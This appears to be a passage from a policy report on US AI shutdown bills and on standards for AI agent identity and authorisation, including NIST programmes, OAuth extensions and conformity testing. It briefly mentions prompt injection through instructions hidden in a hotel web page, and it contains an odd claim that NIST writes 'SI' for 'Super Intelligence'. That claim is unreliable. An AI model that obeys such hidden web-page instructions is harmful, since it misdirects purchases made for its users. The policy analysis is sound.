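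Still, the worry has some basis in the text. The loss-of-control trigger is so broad that a hostile administration could probably find an incident at any large developer. Its order would take effect immediately and would not expire on its own. The order could also require the company to suspend particular users, including any the department considers likely to violate the company's terms of service. The July version of the FRONTIER Act has better safeguards because it sets time limits and requires the Secretary to justify the order at a hearing. Congress could add both to Lieu's bill without slowing the first response.

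Lieu's office argues that the government needs "clear authority and process", and the June action against Anthropic supports this. If officials are going to stop models in an emergency anyway, a law with defined triggers and a right of appeal is better than an export rule written for another purpose.

An attacker who gained control of the shutdown mechanism could also use it to cut off every user of a model, whether for ransom or to disable a rival's services. Forging an order might be easier than breaking into the mechanism. The bill does not specify how a company should check that an order really comes from the department, or how it should protect the mechanism from its own staff. Ordinary security measures would help, such as signed orders and a rule that two people must approve a full shutdown, but they take time, which matters if the model is doing harm.

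Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, answers the industry's concerns more generally: "Brakes are the reason cars go fast." He expects customers to trust developers who can stop their agents. The comparison is apt for a company's own stop controls but less apt for a government order, because drivers usually control their own brakes.

### What the bills leave undefined

The AI Kill Switch Act does not define "shut down". The bill lists this separately from stopping a model's output and ending users' access, so the term presumably means something more, such as ending all internal use or switching off the machines. It can't mean deleting the model, because the company has to preserve the weights. The bill also doesn't specify whether a shutdown includes agents that the model has started at other companies, or what should happen to payments in progress.

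The bill also sets no deadline in seconds or minutes. A company has to act "as soon as practicable", which the department and the company's engineers could interpret differently. The bill does not require regular drills, although the department could add them by rule. The mandatory rules are due within 90 days of enactment, but the department would have 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting a system down. Companies could therefore have to build the shutdown control before the advice on how to build it is published.

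Other proposals leave even more undecided. Bureau of AI notes that neither California's "emergency" standard nor the SAFE AI Act's "serious and immediate danger" standard specifies what evidence would be sufficient. An official would have to decide under pressure whether the evidence met the standard, probably relying on information from the company that wants to avoid the order.

According to Saxena, Lieu argued on 1 December that Congress should set broad standards and let agencies carry them out, because specific requirements might need revisiting as the technology changes. This is a reasonable argument for leaving a response time or a message format out of the law, but a weaker one for leaving out the meaning of "shut down" or the evidence needed for an order, because these determine how much power the law gives the government.

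## How proposals become requirements, and how far this has got

If Congress leaves the details of a shutdown to an agency, the agency will probably look for a technical standard to cite. Engineers have written many documents about AI agents, but few are finished, and even fewer include a way to check whether a product follows them.

### Text, software, tests and duties

People use the word "standard" for four things: an agreed text, working software that follows the text, a conformity test that checks whether a particular product follows it, and a law or contract that requires a company to follow it.

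FAPI, a stricter version of OAuth for banking, has gone from proposal to requirement. Members of the OpenID Foundation approved the text, and banks and software companies built systems that follow it. The Foundation offers self-certification, in which a company runs the official tests on its own system and declares that the system passes. Brazil's open-banking rules then required banks to get certified.

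Proposals for agents have got less far:

| Specification | Agreed text | Working software | Conformity test | Duty to follow it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 | Since 2012 | Widespread | For some versions, such as FAPI | In some sectors, such as banking |
| Model Context Protocol, A2A | Agreed by their own maintainers | Widespread | Automated tests that developers can run themselves | Only under a contract |
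| Web Bot Auth | Working-group draft | Early deployments | None from the IETF, which does not certify products | None |
| AIMS | Working-group draft | Some parts, such as SPIFFE | None from the IETF | None |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Published by Visa | Run by Visa and its partners | Visa approves each agent | For agents that want Visa's approval |

Visa can impose a duty without waiting for a standards body because agents and shops both want access to its network, whereas the IETF has no comparable way to impose one.

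### NIST's programme

NIST can't impose duties on private companies either, but its advice often ends up in contracts and audits. In January 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public how to secure AI agent systems. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents* (2026) summarises the replies. Okta, Cloudflare, Ericsson and others wanted agents to have unique identities and narrow permissions, with revocation at machine speed. Respondents broadly agreed that NIST's existing guidelines on digital identity, SP 800-63, are the right foundation but don't fully cover agents. In its reply, the OpenID Foundation (2026) said the problem is that agent systems need detailed responses from identity infrastructure that many companies have not finished deploying.

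A second consultation overlapped with the first. On 5 February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*, the concept paper for a possible demonstration project, and took comments until 2 April. They asked how agents differ from other software and which standards might need adapting. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* lists the existing standards under consideration, which include the Model Context Protocol, OAuth, OpenID Connect, SPIFFE and SCIM. Most of them are older than language-model agents.

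Later in February, the Center launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. It supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols for agents, and research on agent security and identity. The initiative is a programme of work, so a company cannot comply with it.

*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses. In August, NIST used them for a blog post that recommended several existing practices and promised design principles. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse, apparently the document that the August post had called a draft. On 27 October, Booth (2026) and three colleagues published the promised principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. This is also a blog post, so the tenets are advice.

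The specifications behind the August recommendations are at very different stages:

| What NIST recommended in August | Relevant specifications | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Give each agent its own identifier and credentials | SPIFFE, WIMSE | SPIFFE is published; WIMSE is in draft |
| Use short-lived tokens that work at one service | OAuth 2.0 and its extensions | Published |
| Tie a token to its holder's key | DPoP | Published |
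| Grant narrow permissions | Rich Authorization Requests, AuthZEN | Published, but without common names for limits and actions |
| Reduce authority as one agent passes it to another | Transaction Tokens | Draft |
| Bind a consumer's agent to its user | Work at the FIDO Alliance | Early work |
| Avoid asking people for approval too often | None | Companies are still working out good practice |

The demonstration project has not started. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) would run it, and in mid-November the center's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still described it as "potential". (SI stands for "Super Intelligence", which NIST now writes in place of AI.) The NCCoE had released a summary of the comments and opened an online resource hub, but had not yet drafted a project description or decided whether a demonstration was the best way to help.

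Companies may act on NIST's work before it is finished. IDMWORKS, a consultancy, already recommends the list of candidate standards in NIST's concept paper to identity engineers as useful reading. This gives those candidates an advantage over newer proposals, although NIST has not tested any of the candidates with agents in this project.

### Security controls for government agencies

Another part of NIST's work could become binding sooner. US federal agencies must apply security controls from a NIST catalogue, SP 800-53, to their systems. An overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular kind of system by selecting controls and adding detail. In August 2025, NIST proposed a series of overlays for AI, including one for single agents and one for systems of several agents.

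The catalogue already requires least privilege, meaning that a program should have only the access it needs. If a government department used the booking agent for official travel, an overlay could turn this rule into a requirement that the agent's payment permission cover only one trip. An auditor could then check the permission, and a supplier that wanted the department's business would have to meet the requirement.

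Government agencies may struggle to apply such rules. In August 2026 Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said the government had no single system for identifying AI agents across agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). If two departments identify their agents differently, each could meet the overlay's requirements and still be unable to recognise the other's agents.

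### Harmonised standards in the EU

In the EU, a voluntary standard can gain legal weight without becoming compulsory. If the European Commission accepts a standard that CEN and CENELEC have written at its request, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The text is then a harmonised standard, and a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. A company may use another method, but must then show that the method meets those requirements.

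For the AI Act, the Commission requested standards on ten subjects, including risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and cybersecurity. The standard on human oversight should help companies interpret Article 14's requirement for a way to stop a high-risk system. Delegation between agents is not one of the ten subjects, so even a complete set of standards might not help the hotel in Lisbon check who the reservation agent is acting for.

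The Commission wanted the standards by April 2025, but the committees missed that date. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work, aiming to have the main standards available by the end of 2026. One measure lets them publish a standard without a separate final vote if the earlier public enquiry goes well, which saves months but removes a chance to catch mistakes. The delay was one of the Commission's reasons for postponing the duties on high-risk systems, since companies would otherwise have had to comply before they knew what was required.

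Most providers of the high-risk systems listed in the Act will assess their own conformity, with an outside body involved mainly for some biometric systems. This makes the wording of a harmonised standard more important, because a vague standard would leave each provider to decide whether its own product passes.

### What a conformity test can establish

Testing whether software follows a protocol is fairly simple. A tester sends the airline's server a token meant for another service, and the server passes if it refuses the token. The automated tests for the Model Context Protocol and A2A work this way. They check only whether software exchanges messages correctly, so an agent could pass them all and still book a room in the wrong town.

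Testing the agent's behaviour is harder. Suppose a tester has the booking agent arrange 1,000 trips, each with a $600 limit, and it never overspends. If the agent had an independent 0.3% chance of overspending on each trip, it would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect result (0.997^1000). At the usual 95% confidence level, the test therefore rules out only failure rates above roughly three in 1,000. An agent that passed could still overspend on nearly 3,000 of the next million trips.

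The calculation also assumes that real trips resemble the test trips, but an attacker who hides instructions in a hotel's web page will try to create a situation the tests didn't cover. The result may also no longer apply if the travel company switches to a new model.

A better test targets the ordinary software that enforces the limit. The tester can submit payments that add up to $601 and check that the payment service refuses the last one. The result doesn't depend on what the model has read, so it is much easier to certify compliance with standards that place limits in such software than with standards that require an agent to behave well.

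### ISO/IEC, the ITU, China and the Linux Foundation

ISO/IEC 22989 already has a definition of an AI agent, which includes anything automated that perceives its surroundings, reacts to them and acts in pursuit of its goals. This definition covers even a robot vacuum cleaner, so a contract for a booking agent would need a narrower one. ISO and IEC also publish ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for how organisations manage AI, and auditors can certify companies against it. If the travel company were certified, customers would know that an auditor had examined its procedures, but not whether its agent stays below $600.

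A reader commenting on NIST's August post wrote, without naming a project, that ISO and others are working on standards for agent "harnesses", the programs around the model. The reader suggested combining such standards with identity requirements, which is sensible because the harness holds the agent's credentials and sends its requests.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency whose members are governments, though companies also take part. Its standards arm, ITU-T, publishes Recommendations, which are voluntary unless a country writes them into law. One of them is X.509, the certificate format that WIMSE has adopted. The ITU's older standards can therefore apply to agents without a new ITU protocol.

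China has both recommended and mandatory national standards. A mandatory standard creates a duty without a separate contract. Since September 2025, for example, one has specified how companies must label AI-generated content. It deals with content, so it doesn't provide a way to identify the agent that sends a booking.

Chinese engineers have also worked on how agents find and recognise one another. The Agent Network Protocol, an open-source project that began in China, gives each agent a decentralised identifier, so agents can authenticate each other without a shared login provider. Its founder helped start a W3C Community Group on agent protocols. Engineers from Alibaba and China Mobile have taken their proposals to the IETF instead. This work is therefore less separate from Western efforts than it would appear from a list of national programmes.

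The Linux Foundation set up the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025 with three projects: Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), Block's agent program goose, and OpenAI's AGENTS.md, a format for giving coding agents instructions. Since A2A joined, the foundation has hosted both the leading protocol for connecting agents to tools (MCP) and a leading one for connecting agents to each other (A2A). The projects' maintainers can change a protocol much faster than ISO can, because they don't have to wait for national bodies to vote. Companies that build on these protocols have to keep up with the changes.

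### Extend OAuth or design a new protocol

NIST, AIMS and the Model Context Protocol all rely on existing identity standards, but some engineers think agents need a new protocol. Two proposals, both called AAuth, illustrate the choice. According to *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026), they were developed independently.

Dick Hardt's AAuth is a separate protocol. Each agent signs its requests with its own cryptographic key, so it does not have to register with every service beforehand or carry a token that any thief could use. Hardt edited OAuth 2.0 and is a co-author of its successor, so he knows what OAuth can do. AAuth is now an input to work at the OpenID Foundation.

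Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White's AAuth, a 2025 draft, extends OAuth to people who reach an agent by phone or text message and have no browser in which to approve a request. If the traveller phoned an agent to change her flight, the agent would ask for personal details, such as her date of birth, and send them to an authorisation server in exchange for a token with narrow permissions. The main danger is that the model invents a detail and gets into someone else's account.

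Supporters of reusing existing standards hold that agents mostly need what other software needs, namely an identity, a credential and limited access. NIST agrees that many of the problems are decades old. A reader of NIST's post objects that an agent may have drifted away from what the user wanted even when every identity and permission is valid. Both points seem true, but a new way of signing requests would not capture the user's purpose either.

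The next premise is that extensions can fill the gaps, and OAuth's record here is good. Client ID Metadata Documents removed much of the need for advance registration, and DPoP protects tokens against theft, so OAuth can already address two of the problems that Hardt's design addresses. But a secure booking in Lisbon might require PKCE, DPoP, Rich Authorization Requests and Token Exchange, plus one or two drafts. If the airline and the hotel supported different extensions, the same agent might not work with both, even though both followed OAuth. This is the best argument for a new protocol that includes everything from the start, though agreeing on a fixed set of OAuth extensions, like FAPI for banks, would solve much of the problem.

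Another of NIST's readers, from the company Hushmesh, argues that identity standards leave out the most important problem, which is that an agent inherits the weaknesses of the company that runs it, including its staff, its machines and its handling of keys. When agents from several companies work together, the hotel relies on all of those companies. Hushmesh wants a new architecture that makes these dependencies verifiable. The OpenID Foundation partly agrees. It attributes the most urgent risks to failures of trust rather than of technology, but it recommends building on emerging standards. The hotel would have to decide whose keys to trust under any protocol, so this problem does not show which approach is better.

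Proposals that reuse OAuth are easier to adopt than new protocols. Many services already run OAuth servers, and their engineers know its common flaws. A new protocol starts with no services, and each one that adds it probably has to keep OAuth running for its other customers. Supporters of a new protocol can point to the Model Context Protocol, which spread within months, but it filled a gap because there was no common way to connect models to tools, and its maintainers chose OAuth when they needed authorisation.

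The case for new standards may differ from one function to another. Flanagan separates several functions, including the agent's mission, its identity, the evidence behind a decision, and the policy applied in making it. OAuth and WIMSE already cover identity fairly well but offer much less for the mission, so new work is easiest to justify for the mission. OAuth's existing field for detailed permissions could hold missions written in a common format. The airline would then have to support the new format but could keep its authorisation server.

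### Overlapping bodies and vendors' employees

Critics of the field say that too many bodies write overlapping standards and that most authors work for companies with something to sell.

Flanagan replies to the first that the bodies mostly work on different layers. This is convincing for the IETF and the W3C, but less so within authorisation, where many of the competing drafts come from the same community. In her December survey, she covers only three proposals in detail and remarks on how quickly new ones appear.

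Some overlap is useful because engineers can compare designs before they commit to one. The two rival SCIM proposals for agents led to an effort to merge them. Overlap becomes more expensive once companies deploy incompatible designs. If the airline adopts one AAuth proposal and the hotel adopts the other, the travel company has to build and secure both, which a small competitor may be unable to afford.

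The complaint about vendors also has some basis. The OpenID Foundation's members include technology companies, banks and security vendors. GoDaddy sells internet domain names and, according to the Technology Policy Institute, told NIST about its name service for agents, which is built on domain names. Okta sells identity software and wants agents to be "first-class digital identities". The advice can still be sound, because these companies also run the systems that attackers target and know which designs fail in practice.

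Companies can follow most of the IETF's drafts without buying from the vendors that helped to write them, so these drafts do not lock customers in. Any identity provider can implement the cross-company grant that Okta's engineers helped to write, whereas an agent needs Visa's approval to use Visa's protocol. However, a large vendor that helped to write a draft will often have the first product that supports it.

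Vendors may have more influence over which problems get attention first. Companies buy identity software for their employees and their own agents, and standards for that market are the most advanced. The traveller and the small hotel don't pay anyone to attend meetings. NIST's consultations and the IETF's mailing lists are open to them, but following either takes time that a hotel owner doesn't have. NIST's first project also leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources, and the hotel would see the booking agent as one of these. Hogan Lovells reports that later stages may include such agents. For now, the hotel will probably depend on whatever its booking software or card network supports.
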